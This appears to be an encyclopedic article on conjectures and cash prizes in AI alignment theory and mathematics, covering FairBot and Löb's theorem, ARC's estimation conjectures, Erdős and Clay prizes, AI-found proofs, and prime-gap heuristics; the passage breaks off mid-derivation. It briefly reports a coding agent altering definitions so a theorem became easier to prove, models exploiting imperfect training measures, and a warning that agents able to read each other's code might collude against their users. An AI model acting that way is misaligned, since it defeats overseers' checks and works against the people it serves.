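# Precisely stated conjectures and prizes in AI alignment theory

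## What a precisely stated conjecture is, and why alignment researchers want them

A conjecture is an exact mathematical statement that somebody believes and nobody has proved. A proof would show that it is true, and a counterexample, a single case in which it fails, would show that it is false. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, have stated some of their ideas as conjectures, often with a cash prize for whoever finds the answer. They are a minority. Most alignment theory consists of essays, analogies and thought experiments, and the people who write conjectures hope to make some of its disputes precise enough to settle with mathematics.

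### The alignment problem and its informal arguments

Developers train an AI system to score well on a measure they choose, but the measure is only a stand-in for what they want. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) defines the alignment problem as the gap between the two. Its running example is a self-driving car. Nobody can write "drive safely and comfortably" as a formula, so engineers might train the car to imitate human drivers. Because hazards are rare in the data, a model can then improve its score by predicting ordinary traffic slightly better while getting worse at avoiding hazards. Greater capability makes the problem harder, since a stronger system can exploit subtler gaps. For instance, a coding model may write a program that passes every test its developers supplied but fails on an input they didn't anticipate.

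Nobody can safely put a very advanced AI system where it could do serious harm and watch whether it does, as Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute point out in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026). Researchers instead study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and judge what the results imply for the system they care about. The paper calls this kind of judgement a fuzzy task, because it has no clear criterion of success and reasonable experts may disagree about the answer. Proving a theorem is one of its examples of the opposite, a crisp task. Physicists have misjudged things badly too. In the nineteenth century most of them believed that light travels through an invisible aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced them to give up the idea. Alignment researchers have no equally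 safe way to find out that they are wrong.

As a result, disagreements last. In August 2026, for example, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), debated Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK institute. *Transcript*, by the pseudonymous gustaf (2026), records that they began by listing their disagreements. Yudkowsky expected that current human institutions could not align superhuman AI, and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

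In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Carlsmith sorts research by how people check it. Sometimes they only need to see whether a number went up. In normal science and mathematics, they can use experiments or proofs. In what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, they have neither and must rely on thinking, and humanity has a much weaker record of reaching consensus. Conceptual research includes philosophy, futurism, and part of alignment research. Writing a conjecture is an attempt to move a question from conceptual research into mathematics.

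*A computational no-coincidence principle*, a paper from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explains why ARC wanted a precise conjecture. ARC is a non-profit that works on alignment theory and is unconnected to the ARC Prize for AI puzzles. Its researchers believe that all surprising mathematical structure has an explanation. Some colleagues elsewhere shared this intuition and others did not, but the claim was so loose that it was hard to argue about. This is partly why ARC wrote its no-coincidence conjecture. If the conjecture is false, ARC wants to know, because it might then stop believing that neural networks are explainable in its sense and turn to other research.

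### One intuition in three forms

AI agents are starting to deal with one another, and one agent may be able to read another's code, which plausibly makes trust easier. Levine (2026) develops this idea into a theorem in *Math for AI safety*, a survey that invites mathematicians into the field.

One research question is when programs that can read each other's source code will cooperate. It can lead to a decade of work, but no particular result would count as the answer.

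When an open problem states its requirements, researchers can reject a proposed solution that fails one of them. One such problem uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. The problem is to find a program that plays the game once, cooperates with programs like itself, and never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. One candidate is CliqueBot, which cooperates exactly when the opponent's code is identical to its own. Nobody can exploit CliqueBot, but it defects against a program that behaves identically and differs only in formatting. Levine therefore looks for a program that responds to what its opponent does rather than to how the opponent's code is written. People still have to judge whether the list of requirements is complete and what "like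 itself" should mean.

A precisely stated conjecture removes the need for that judgement. Let FairBot be the program that cooperates if and only if it can prove, in Peano Arithmetic (PA), that its opponent cooperates with it. PA is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express statements about programs. The exact claim is that PA proves that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. This is far from obvious, because each program has to prove that the other cooperates, so one might expect an endless regress.

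Barász, Christiano and colleagues proved the claim. As Levine explains, the argument rests on Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. In the notation used here, □φ means "the statement φ has a proof in PA". By Löb's theorem, if PA proves that □φ implies φ, then PA also proves φ. Here, φ is the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If a PA proof of φ exists, each FairBot will eventually find the proof it needs and cooperate. PA can verify this, so it proves that □φ implies φ, and by Löb's theorem it proves φ. If PA proves only true facts about what the programs do, FairBot is also safe from exploitation, because it cooperates only when PA proves that its opponent cooperates.

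The theorem proves that this sort of cooperation is possible, but it doesn't prove that the cooperation is good for people. Levine warns that agents that can read each other might also collude against the humans they work for.

### Proof, counterexample, independence and Lean

A proof is a chain of steps, each of which follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from earlier steps. A disproof can be much shorter, because a single counterexample is enough. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, was that certain polynomial maps, which can be undone near every point, can be undone everywhere by another polynomial map. On 20 July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, according to the references of *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization* (2026).

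Some statements can be neither proved nor refuted from ZFC, the list of axioms on which nearly all mathematics rests. Such statements are called independent of ZFC. The best-known example is the continuum hypothesis, that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel showed in 1940 that ZFC cannot refute it, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that ZFC cannot prove it. A prize for settling an independent statement could go unclaimed forever. *OEIS Open* (2026), a test of language models on 492 conjectures about integer sequences, warns that some of its own problems may be independent. The Alignment Research Center thinks its no-coincidence conjecture, if true, is probably independent too.

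Referees can miss errors in long proofs. Lean is a computer language for writing proofs, and a program called the kernel checks every step. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a public collection led by Google DeepMind, contains 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, including 1,642 open conjectures. Each open conjecture ends in a placeholder, which the solver replaces with a proof for the kernel to accept or reject. The collection already contained a statement of the Jacobian conjecture when the counterexample appeared, so a formal disproof of that statement could confirm the result using wording the solver hadn't chosen for convenience.

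Lean does not check whether a statement means what its author intended. Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* have corrected 291 statements that failed to capture the intended problem. They run automated provers on the collection, and when they inspect the resulting proofs and disproofs, they mostly find mistakes in the wording. Sometimes the original problem is at fault. Attempts to formalise one of Paul Erdős's problems showed that it needed several more hypotheses. AI tools add another risk. The Manifund funding proposal *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean* describes a coding agent that changed definitions so that a theorem became simpler to prove.

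*OEIS Open* observes that conjectures about integer sequences are fairly safe in this respect because they involve little beyond integers and elementary operations. Conjectures in alignment involve more complex objects. *Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance*, written soon after OpenAI announced its o3 model in late 2024, urged alignment theorists to prepare hundreds of formal questions for future AI provers. Its author then tried to start, and found that Lean's users had not yet formalised most of the necessary concepts, including Nash equilibria and computational complexity.

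A trivial resolution is a proof or refutation that exploits an accident of the wording without addressing the underlying idea. ARC had to rule one out in 2026. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports on a conjecture about estimating the average output of a program that starts from random inputs. The usual method is to run the program on n random inputs and take the mean. The expected squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the total over all n is infinite, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. ARC conjectured that some estimator always achieves a finite total by working from the structure of the program, which amounts to a logarithmic speedup. Its researchers found estimators that do so for several problems, but an internal OpenAI model then found a counterexample to the general claim.

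ARC verified the counterexample in Lean, and its researchers studied it until they were confident that it exposes a fundamental obstacle rather than a loophole. It refutes only a version of the conjecture that counts how often an estimator queries its input. Extending the result to computing time may require an unproven assumption, though Hilton and colleagues consider the main conjecture very likely false.

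The refuted conjecture was a substitute for a vaguer belief. ARC's central belief, the matching sampling principle, is that a "mechanistic" estimator always exists that does at least as well as sampling, but nobody has defined "mechanistic" exactly. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) calls the principle a "semi-formalization". If the refuted conjecture, which was stronger, had been true, researchers might have dropped the vague word and searched for any estimator that strictly beats sampling. That target is exact, and AI systems handle exact targets much better than vague ones. The substitute would still have been imperfect, because quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which spread their sample points evenly, often beat sampling in the same way without being mechanistic. The refutation disproved only the exact conjecture, so how much it should weaken belief in the principle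 is a matter of judgement. ARC stopped giving priority to this line of research but lowered its confidence in the principle only slightly.

### When work accumulates

Research accumulates when later results use earlier statements, when people find and correct errors in public, and when settled questions stay settled. The FairBot theorem, for example, used Löb's theorem. But the original FairBot searches through proofs of any length, which no real computer can do, so Andrew Critch defined a version that looks only at proofs of up to k symbols and analysed when two copies cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues have since formalised this kind of game theory in Lean, with software that writes the cooperation proofs for pairs of programs. Levine now asks how large k must be, and states the question exactly: if the hypothesis of Löb's theorem has a proof of k symbols, how long can the shortest proof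 of its conclusion be? A polynomial bound with explicit constants would show how much proof length is enough for cooperation, not just that cooperation is possible. Levine also asks solvers to establish, for a specific proof system, a condition that Critch's argument requires, which is the kind of gap that is easy to miss in an essay.

A precise statement also lets people outside the group that posed it work on the problem. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* starts from a slightly weakened form of ARC's statement and proves a conditional result: if one further unproven assumption holds, the weakened form implies an arbitrarily stronger version of itself.

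Less exact ideas can also lead to later work. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes how the matching sampling principle gave ARC concrete technical problems, and how progress on those clarified the larger picture, which in turn led to more technical progress. But this is an insider's view of one organisation, and outsiders would find it harder to check than a theorem.

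A theorem can be proved and still leave open the worry that motivated it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua treat human intentions as a large population of separate requirements, and ask whether a system that meets the requirements in its training also meets the rest. They prove that the difference in how well it meets the two groups can be estimated to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, by drawing 8·log(4/δ)/ε² fresh requirements and using 1/ε examples for each, both rounded up. For an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, that comes to 3,506 requirements with ten examples each, plus as many examples again from the training requirements. But the theorem takes the population of requirements as given, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open whether that population captures what people want.

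Much of the difficulty therefore lies in the definitions. The Manifund proposal concedes that theoretical AI safety lacks good definitions and conjectures more than it lacks proofs. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician Bessis recalls a theorem that was plainly true as soon as it was conceived and straightforward to prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should exist and finding the concepts that made it easy to express. As AI systems get better at proofs, more of the human work shifts to finding definitions and conjectures. ARC spent about a person-year on its refuted conjecture, which Hilton and colleagues now consider a strategic mistake, mainly because it was predictable that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving the problem for them.

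### Three kinds of prize

Prizes in alignment differ in much the same ways as Carlsmith's kinds of research. A bounty goes to whoever meets a stated condition, such as proving a given theorem. The Manifund proposal includes a pure form of bounty, in which the organiser publishes a statement in Lean, software checks that a submitted proof matches it, and the organiser pays. Because no one judges whether the result is worthwhile, a careless statement may oblige the organiser to pay for a trivial resolution.

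Other contests rank entries by a numerical score. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026) offers a prize pool of at least $100,000 for better estimation algorithms. An entry takes the weights of a randomly generated neural network, initially one with eight hidden layers of 256 units, and estimates the network's average output on random inputs. Anyone can verify that one entry scores better than another, but no score can prove that a better algorithm is impossible.

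In a judged contest, a panel rewards the entries it likes best, and no condition settles who has won. This suits questions that nobody yet knows how to state exactly. For example, *Consider trying Vivek Hebbar's alignment exercises* advertised a list of problems that were "basically research questions", with prizes from MIRI, and somebody has to decide which responses to such questions are good. The winning ideas may be excellent, but the award doesn't establish a result that later researchers could build on.

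The record partly shows how well conjectures and prizes have served alignment theory. One can check whether anyone settled a statement, whether the answer bore on the idea behind it or only on its wording, whether later work used it, and whether the people who posed it changed their plans. Mathematics, physics and computer science have worked with unproved statements for much longer, and their history offers some guidance on what makes one productive. It offers less guidance on the most important question for alignment, which is whether a correct theory of this kind would make a real AI system any safer.

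## Cash prizes for mathematical problems

Mathematicians offered money for proofs long before alignment researchers did. Paul Erdős promised small sums for solutions to hundreds of problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of seven problems.

### Erdős's bounties

Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, offered prizes from $25 to several thousand dollars for problems he had devised. Quanta Magazine's *Cash for Math* (2017) traces the habit to the cafés of early twentieth-century Poland, where mathematicians would stake a bottle of wine or a meal on a new problem. Erdős set each prize by how hard the problem seemed. His friend Ronald Graham recalled that Erdős would think about a problem for a while, fail to solve it, and then guess whether it was worth $25 or $100. Sometimes he offered separate prizes for parts of a question. One such question concerns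 the size of the smallest group of people that must contain either n mutual acquaintances or n mutual strangers. In the list kept by Chung and Graham, in *Erdős on Graphs*, proving that the nth root of this number approaches a limit as n grows is worth $100, and finding the limit is worth $250.

Erdős paid his first large sum, $1,000, to Endre Szemerédi in 1974 for proving that any set containing a positive share of the whole numbers contains evenly spaced runs of every finite length, such as 5, 11, 17, 23. Ben Green and Terence Tao later used this theorem to show that the primes also contain such runs of every length. Others asked how large a subset of the first N numbers can be if it avoids runs of length k. Szemerédi's theorem shows only that the subset's share of the N numbers shrinks to zero as N grows. The database Erdős Problems records the improvements since, including Timothy Gowers's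 2001 bound of N/(log log N)^c, up to a constant factor, where c is a small positive number that depends on k.

The $10,000 prize concerned large gaps between consecutive primes. Near a large number N, primes are on average about log N apart. Robert Rankin proved in 1938 that some gaps are longer than this by a factor of at least a constant times

log log N · log log log log N / (log log log N)².

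Erdős offered the money for a proof that the constant can be arbitrarily large. James Maynard proved this in 2014, and Kevin Ford, Green, Sergei Konyagin and Tao proved it independently the same year. Erdős himself had thought the sum a little rash, and Graham contributed half of it.

Graham, who managed the prize fund, would not pay for a result that nearly proved a conjecture. A conjecture from the 1930s is that any 2^(n−2) + 1 points in the plane, with no three on a line, include the corners of a convex polygon with n sides. Andrew Suk came very close in 2016 by proving that 2^(n+o(n)) points are enough, where o(n) becomes negligible relative to n as n grows. Graham admired the work but withheld the $500 prize, because after one exception it would be "hard to know where to draw the line".

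The Combinatorics Foundation now promises in *Erdős Problems* to honour the rewards "within reason", provided that Erdős offered them in print. The problems are in a public database that Thomas Bloom founded. An entry such as Bloom's *Erdős Problem #143* lists partial results, whether anyone has written the statement in Lean, and who is working on it. By 17 October 2026 the database held 1,221 problems, of which 576 were resolved, according to *Erdős problems in the AI era* (2026). The resolved share has risen from 35.5% to 47.2% since that page's first snapshot, though the dates alone can't show how much of the rise is due to AI.

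### The Clay Millennium Prizes

The Clay Mathematics Institute chose its seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000. Like a bounty, each prize poses an exact question, but the institute has a good deal of discretion over payment. Its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) requires a solution to appear first in a suitable refereed publication. After at least two years, if mathematicians around the world generally accept the result, the institute decides whether to appoint a committee of at least three people to examine it. The institute takes no direct submissions and does not have to explain its decisions.

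Some of that discretion guards against trivial resolutions. For five of the problems, if a counterexample shows only that the statement needs rewording, the institute may give the person who found it a small award and keep the $1 million for the reworded problem. For the other two, Navier–Stokes and P versus NP, a proof in either direction can win the full prize.

So far the institute has awarded one of the prizes, to Grigori Perelman for the Poincaré conjecture, which characterises the three-dimensional sphere. Perelman, who had already declined the Fields Medal, refused it. According to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), he objected that the institute had not also honoured Richard Hamilton, whose work he considered important to his own. Under the current rules, which date from 2018, the institute must consider whether a solution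 depends crucially on earlier published insights, and may include their author in the award.

### What the money does

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) says the prizes were meant to show the public that mathematics still has important open problems, to emphasise the value of working on the hardest ones, and to recognise historic achievements. It does not list paying people to work as a purpose. Other mathematicians could tell from the size of an Erdős prize how hard an expert thought the problem was, which they cannot tell from a flat $1 million. Erdős's prizes could also confer status. Szemerédi later won the Abel Prize, one of the highest honours in mathematics, mainly for work that grew out of the $1,000 problem.

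It is less clear that prizes make people work harder. Graham recalled that Szemerédi took up the problem because he "could certainly use the money". But Perelman turned down $1 million, and OpenAI spent more than that on computing to solve a problem whose prize it does not intend to claim. None of these cases shows how much effort a prize adds. That would require comparing prize problems with equally hard and famous ones that carried no reward.

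### How the wording decided Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f, with div u = 0.

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity, and f an outside force such as gravity. The condition div u = 0 means the fluid cannot be compressed. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in finite time, which they call blowup.

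In the official problem description, *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, Fefferman (2022) asks for a proof of any one of four statements, a choice meant to give solvers "reasonable leeway". Statements A and B say that with zero force, every smooth start leads to a flow that stays smooth forever. Statements C and D say that for some smooth start and some smooth force, no such flow exists. A and C concern infinite space, while B and D concern space that repeats periodically.

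A and C could both have been true, because C permits a force and A does not. A proof of smoothness and a proof of breakdown would then each have met the official terms.

C and D allow a force but require it to remain smooth. If a solver chooses any flow that blows up, substitutes it into the equation, and calls whatever is left over the force, that force normally blows up as well. To keep the force smooth, the solver needs a flow in which huge terms cancel almost perfectly. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa spent several years on this approach. As Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains, they combined infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution with a smooth force. The combined flow blew up, but the combined force was rough, so it did not satisfy the official statement.

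On 7 September 2026 Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced blowup with a smooth force for several related equations. The most important were the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Tao (2026) called this "a remarkable achievement". About twelve hours later OpenAI announced the same result for Navier–Stokes itself. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a solution in which a fluid initially at rest forms a vortex that spirals inwards, stretching and speeding up while its total energy stays finite. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and another model translated it into Lean in 17 hours. The result establishes both C and D.

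Most experts, however, had been leaving out the force when they wrote the problem down, because they assumed it made no difference, so the proof did not answer the question that many of them had in mind. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* therefore reported that the problem was solved as written, but that some mathematicians might call the solution a loophole. The solution was still nontrivial, since keeping the force smooth was very hard, and Fefferman had deliberately allowed a force. He told Quanta Magazine that he was thrilled.

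On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster proved blowup with no outside force, making heavy use of AI. According to Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, they first computed an approximate solution that repeats its own shape at ever smaller scales. They then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. If Fefferman had set the force to zero in all four statements, OpenAI's September proof would not have qualified, and the November proof would probably have been the first to qualify.

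### The dispute over credit

Buckmaster and Alpöge had been using models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and they believed their prompts were private. Scientific American reports that, in Buckmaster's account, OpenAI concentrated on the forcing approach only after it heard rumours of the pair's progress. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had been given their prompts, and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said no. But Buckmaster says he got no answer when he asked about training on user data, and he has said he doesn't know whether OpenAI used the pair's data. He also alleges that Bubeck offered him sole authorship of a paper on the Navier–Stokes result, leaving out Alpöge, who works for a competitor.

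OpenAI agrees that rumours prompted its effort, which began on 1 September. It says it assigned all four official statements to separate groups of agents, then moved most of its resources to Navier–Stokes after some agents unexpectedly proved blowup for the Euler equations without a force. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before that work was public, or accessed specific user data to solve the problem. In its announcement, OpenAI conceded that it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. It recognises the pair's priority on the Euler equations with a force, and says it offered them a joint announcement.

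Lean can't resolve this dispute. The mathematician Olga Holtz pointed out that verification shows a proof is correct, but not whether the discovery was fair (quoted in Torres 2026, *No. 025*). The Clay rules help with one part of the dispute. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa published their approach first, so the institute could include them in an award, and Fefferman calls them the heroes of the story. But the rule covers published insights, and Buckmaster and OpenAI are arguing about unpublished drafts.

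### What AI provers have changed

The Jacobian conjecture shows how short an answer can be. A polynomial map moves each point of space to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in the old ones. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or squeezes volume near each point. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* reports that several published proofs turned out to contain subtle errors.

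The counterexample that Alpöge found with Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 fits in a social media post, which Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) reproduces. With u standing for 1 + xy, it sends the point (x, y, z) to

(u³z + y²u(3u + 1), y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(3u + 1), 2x − 3x²y − x³z).

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends the three points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. Anyone can check this by hand in a few minutes. The conjecture is therefore false in three or more dimensions, although the counterexample leaves the two-dimensional case open.

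It also explains very little. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* that Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, complained that such results give the "how" without the "why". Long proofs can have the same defect. On the day of the November Navier–Stokes proof, Alpöge also released a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, found by an internal AI model. This result implies the original Riemann hypothesis, another of the Clay problems. The proof is enormous and exists only in Lean, and Tao expects mathematicians to need some time to digest it. The Clay Mathematics Institute responded in December that the principles behind its rules remain valid, including acceptance based on understanding. Under the two-year rule, nobody can receive a prize for any of these proofs before the autumn of 2028.

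In August 2026 OpenAI released *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science*, a collection of ten results by an internal model. They include disproofs of two conjectures by Erdős, one made jointly with Miklós Simonovits. Another result concerns the Cohn–Elkies linear program, a standard method for finding upper limits on how densely equal balls can fill a space of many dimensions. The model proved that in high dimensions d the best limit this method can give shrinks roughly like 2^(−0.6044d). The best general exponent since 1978 had been about 0.5991. Researchers had conjectured the exact rate in 2020, so the model had a precise target.

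Proofs like these take little human time, but the computing can be expensive. For Navier–Stokes it cost several million dollars by Bubeck's estimate, and at least $10 million according to Daily Baltic. Even so, a famous list of problems can now influence what a company's agents work on, as well as what people spend their careers on. OpenAI ran its system on every open Millennium problem, and moved agents from the others to Navier–Stokes when that looked most promising. Sponsors' guesses at difficulty have become less reliable, because a good search may solve a problem that people failed to solve for 87 years.

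People still chose and worded these problems. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told Roytburg in July that when machines pose questions, the results are "either boring or obviously true or obviously false". That judgement may not last, since in the same interview he doubted that AI could yet write a delicate 150-page proof, and four months later Alpöge released the proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. For now, a sponsor who offers a bounty should expect an AI system to try the problem exactly as worded soon, and should put much of the effort into the wording before announcing the prize.

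## Heuristic predictions in number theory and physics that were later proved

Mathematicians often have good reasons to believe a conjecture long before anyone can prove it. Many of these reasons are heuristic arguments, which support an answer without proving it, usually by treating quantities as independent or random unless there is a known reason not to. Such arguments have given exact predictions about prime numbers and about disordered magnets called spin glasses. Mathematicians have since proved the main prediction about spin glasses. They have proved some of the predictions about primes and refuted others, and the most famous is still open.

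### Random primes and twin primes

In 1936 the Swedish mathematician Harald Cramér modelled the primes as a random set that includes each whole number n from 3 upwards independently with probability 1/log n, where log is the natural logarithm. This probability matches the average spacing of the primes near n. Questions about the random set are easier to answer than the same questions about the primes. Banks, Ford and Tao explain in *Large prime gaps and probabilistic models* (2019) that the number of elements of the random set up to x almost certainly stays within about √x of the sum of 1/log n. The same statement about the primes is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, which remains unproved.

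Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. In Cramér's model, n and n + 2 both appear with probability about 1/log²n. Adding up these probabilities for n up to one million gives an estimate of about 6,247 pairs. The simpler estimate N/log²N gives about 5,239 when N is one million. It is lower because it applies the density at N to all the smaller numbers, where primes are more common. The true count is 8,169, so even the higher estimate is almost a quarter too low.

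It misses them because it ignores divisibility. Two unrelated whole numbers are both odd with probability 1/4, but n and n + 2 are both odd with probability 1/2, since n + 2 is odd whenever n is. This doubles the estimate. For an odd prime p, two unrelated numbers both avoid being multiples of p with probability (1 − 1/p)². For n and n + 2 the probability is 1 − 2/p, because n must avoid two of the p possible remainders. The estimate therefore needs a further factor of

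(1 − 2/p) / (1 − 1/p)² = p(p − 2) / (p − 1)²

for each odd prime. The factor is 3/4 for 3, 15/16 for 5 and 35/36 for 7, and it quickly approaches 1. Multiplying all of these by the initial 2 gives about 1.32. G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood had already conjectured the corrected formula in 1923, by a different method. With the careful sum, it comes within 1% of the truth.

| Estimate of twin prime pairs below one million | Result | Error |
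|---|---|---|
| N/log²N | 5,239 | −36% |
| Sum of 1/log²n | 6,247 | −24% |
| 1.32 × N/log²N | 6,917 | −15% |
| 1.32 × sum of 1/log²n | 8,248 | +1% |
| True count | 8,169 | |

The Hardy–Littlewood conjecture covers any fixed pattern of k numbers. If the numbers in the pattern leave r different remainders on division by a prime p, the factor for p is (1 − r/p)/(1 − 1/p)^k. For the pattern n, n + 1, the factor for 2 is zero, because one of the two numbers is always even. But Cramér's model gives infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1 with probability one, although 2 and 3 are the only such pair.

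Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, use this example to distinguish two ways a heuristic estimate can go wrong. The true count may differ from the estimate by chance, and the model predicts how large such differences should be. Somebody may also notice a relationship that the argument overlooked, in which case even a conclusion with probability one can be overturned. The three researchers, all at ARC when they wrote the paper, want to turn this kind of reasoning into an algorithm, which they call a heuristic estimator. They sampled Wikipedia's list of 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory, and judged that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of them. About 30% followed from Cramér's model. They warn against taking these figures too seriously, since they judged the arguments themselves.

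Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes, or the stronger claim that the Hardy–Littlewood formula counts them correctly. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes lie within 70 million of each other. The twin prime conjecture requires lowering that bound to 2. Others soon reduced it to 246, and Stadlmann (2026), in *Bounded gaps between primes*, lowered it to 240 at the end of August 2026. On 3 September an AI system from the company Axiom reached 212, and a few hours later OpenAI's GPT-6 reached 186, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *张益唐孪生素数猜想，被GPT-6破新纪录* (2026).

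### Where the random model fails

Cramér used his model to predict the longest gaps between primes. The probability that the k numbers after n are all missing from the random set is about (1 − 1/log n)^k, or e^(−k/log n). If k is c·log²n, this equals n^(−c). The sum of these probabilities over all n is finite when c is greater than 1 and infinite when c is less than 1. The random set should therefore have finitely many gaps longer than c·log²n when c is greater than 1 and infinitely many when c is less than 1, so the record gap up to x should grow like log²x. Cramér proved this for the random set and suggested that the primes might behave similarly.

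The model also predicts that an interval of length (log x)³ just above x contains about (log x)² primes, with a percentage error that shrinks to zero as x grows. In 1985 Helmut Maier proved this false. *Primes in short intervals* (2020) states his theorem for every exponent above 2, not just 3. For each exponent, the number of primes exceeds the prediction by at least a fixed percentage in infinitely many intervals and falls short by at least a fixed percentage in infinitely many others.

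Divisibility is again the cause. Let Q be the product of all the primes up to some limit. A number mQ + j shares a factor with Q exactly when j does, so the numbers just above any multiple of Q repeat the pattern of small prime factors found just above zero. This pattern can leave noticeably more or fewer candidates for primes than an average stretch of the same length, and Cramér's coin-flip model does not account for it.

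In 1995 Andrew Granville used this to revise the prediction for prime gaps. He took Q to be the product of the primes up to about log x and considered an interval of length y = log²x just above a multiple of Q. A number at distance j above the multiple is divisible by one of these small primes exactly when j is. Since log x = √y, any j up to y that is not divisible by a small prime must be 1 or a prime. This leaves about y/log y candidates, which is y/(2 log log x). By a theorem of Mertens, an average interval of this length has about e^(−γ)·y/log log x candidates, where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. This is larger by a factor of 2e^(−γ), or about 1.123. With fewer candidates to eliminate, a gap can be longer by the same factor, so record gaps should eventually reach at least 1.123·log²x.

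The data don't show this. Banks and colleagues note that, apart from small primes, the largest gap relative to log²x below 10^18 is the gap of 1,132 after the prime 1,693,182,318,746,371. At that size, Cramér's formula gives about 1,230 and Granville's about 1,381. An older guess, log x·(log x − log log x), gives 1,105 and fits the known records well. The only known gaps that exceed log²p, where p is the prime before the gap, are those after 2, 3 and 7. *The distribution of maximal prime gaps in Cramer's probabilistic model of primes* (2014) cites a check of every prime up to 4 × 10^18 and describes Cramér's conjecture as likely to be true. According to *Maximal gaps between prime k-tuples* (2013), Maier did not seem to think that his theorem seriously threatened the conjecture. Still, agreement with the data is weak evidence, because Granville's argument depends on log log x, which is only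 about 3.7 at 10^18.

Banks and colleagues propose a random model of the primes that accounts for divisibility. For each prime p up to about n^0.56, they pick a remainder at random and delete every number that has that remainder when divided by p. A real prime n only has to avoid multiples of primes up to √n, but treating those conditions as independent gives a density of 1.123/log n, which is too high. Continuing to n^0.56 gives the correct density. They proved that this random set satisfies the Hardy–Littlewood formula with a small error. The model also gives a precise prediction for the largest gaps between primes up to x. The predicted size is at least about 1.123·log²x, but its exact value depends on an unsolved problem about how many numbers such deletions can remove from an interval.

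### The Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model

In an alloy of gold with a little iron, each iron atom acts as a tiny magnet, called a spin. Depending on the distance between them, some pairs of spins have less energy when they point the same way and others when they point opposite ways. The pairs cannot all be in their lower-energy arrangement at once. Parisi's *Nobel Lecture* (2023) compares this to seating guests when John wants to sit with Fred, and Fred with Bob, but John and Bob hate each other.

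In 1975 David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick studied a simplified version in which every spin interacts with every other. Each of N spins σᵢ is +1 or −1, and the energy of an arrangement σ is

H(σ) = −(1/√N) Σ gᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ,

where the sum runs over all pairs and each gᵢⱼ is an independent random number from the standard normal distribution. One natural question is how low the energy per spin can go when N is large. Physicists approach it through the sum Z of e^(−βH(σ)) over all 2^N arrangements, where β is the inverse of the temperature. At low temperatures, the arrangements with the least energy dominate Z, so log Z reveals the minimum. Its derivatives also give the entropy. Since the couplings gᵢⱼ are random, the physicists needed the average of log Z, which is hard to compute directly.

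The replica trick replaces the logarithm with powers, using the identity

log Z = lim (Zⁿ − 1)/n as n → 0.

When n is a whole number, Zⁿ is the corresponding sum for n copies, or replicas, of the system with the same couplings. Because the average of e^(tg) for a standard normal g is e^(t²/2), averaging over the couplings turns each term of this sum into approximately

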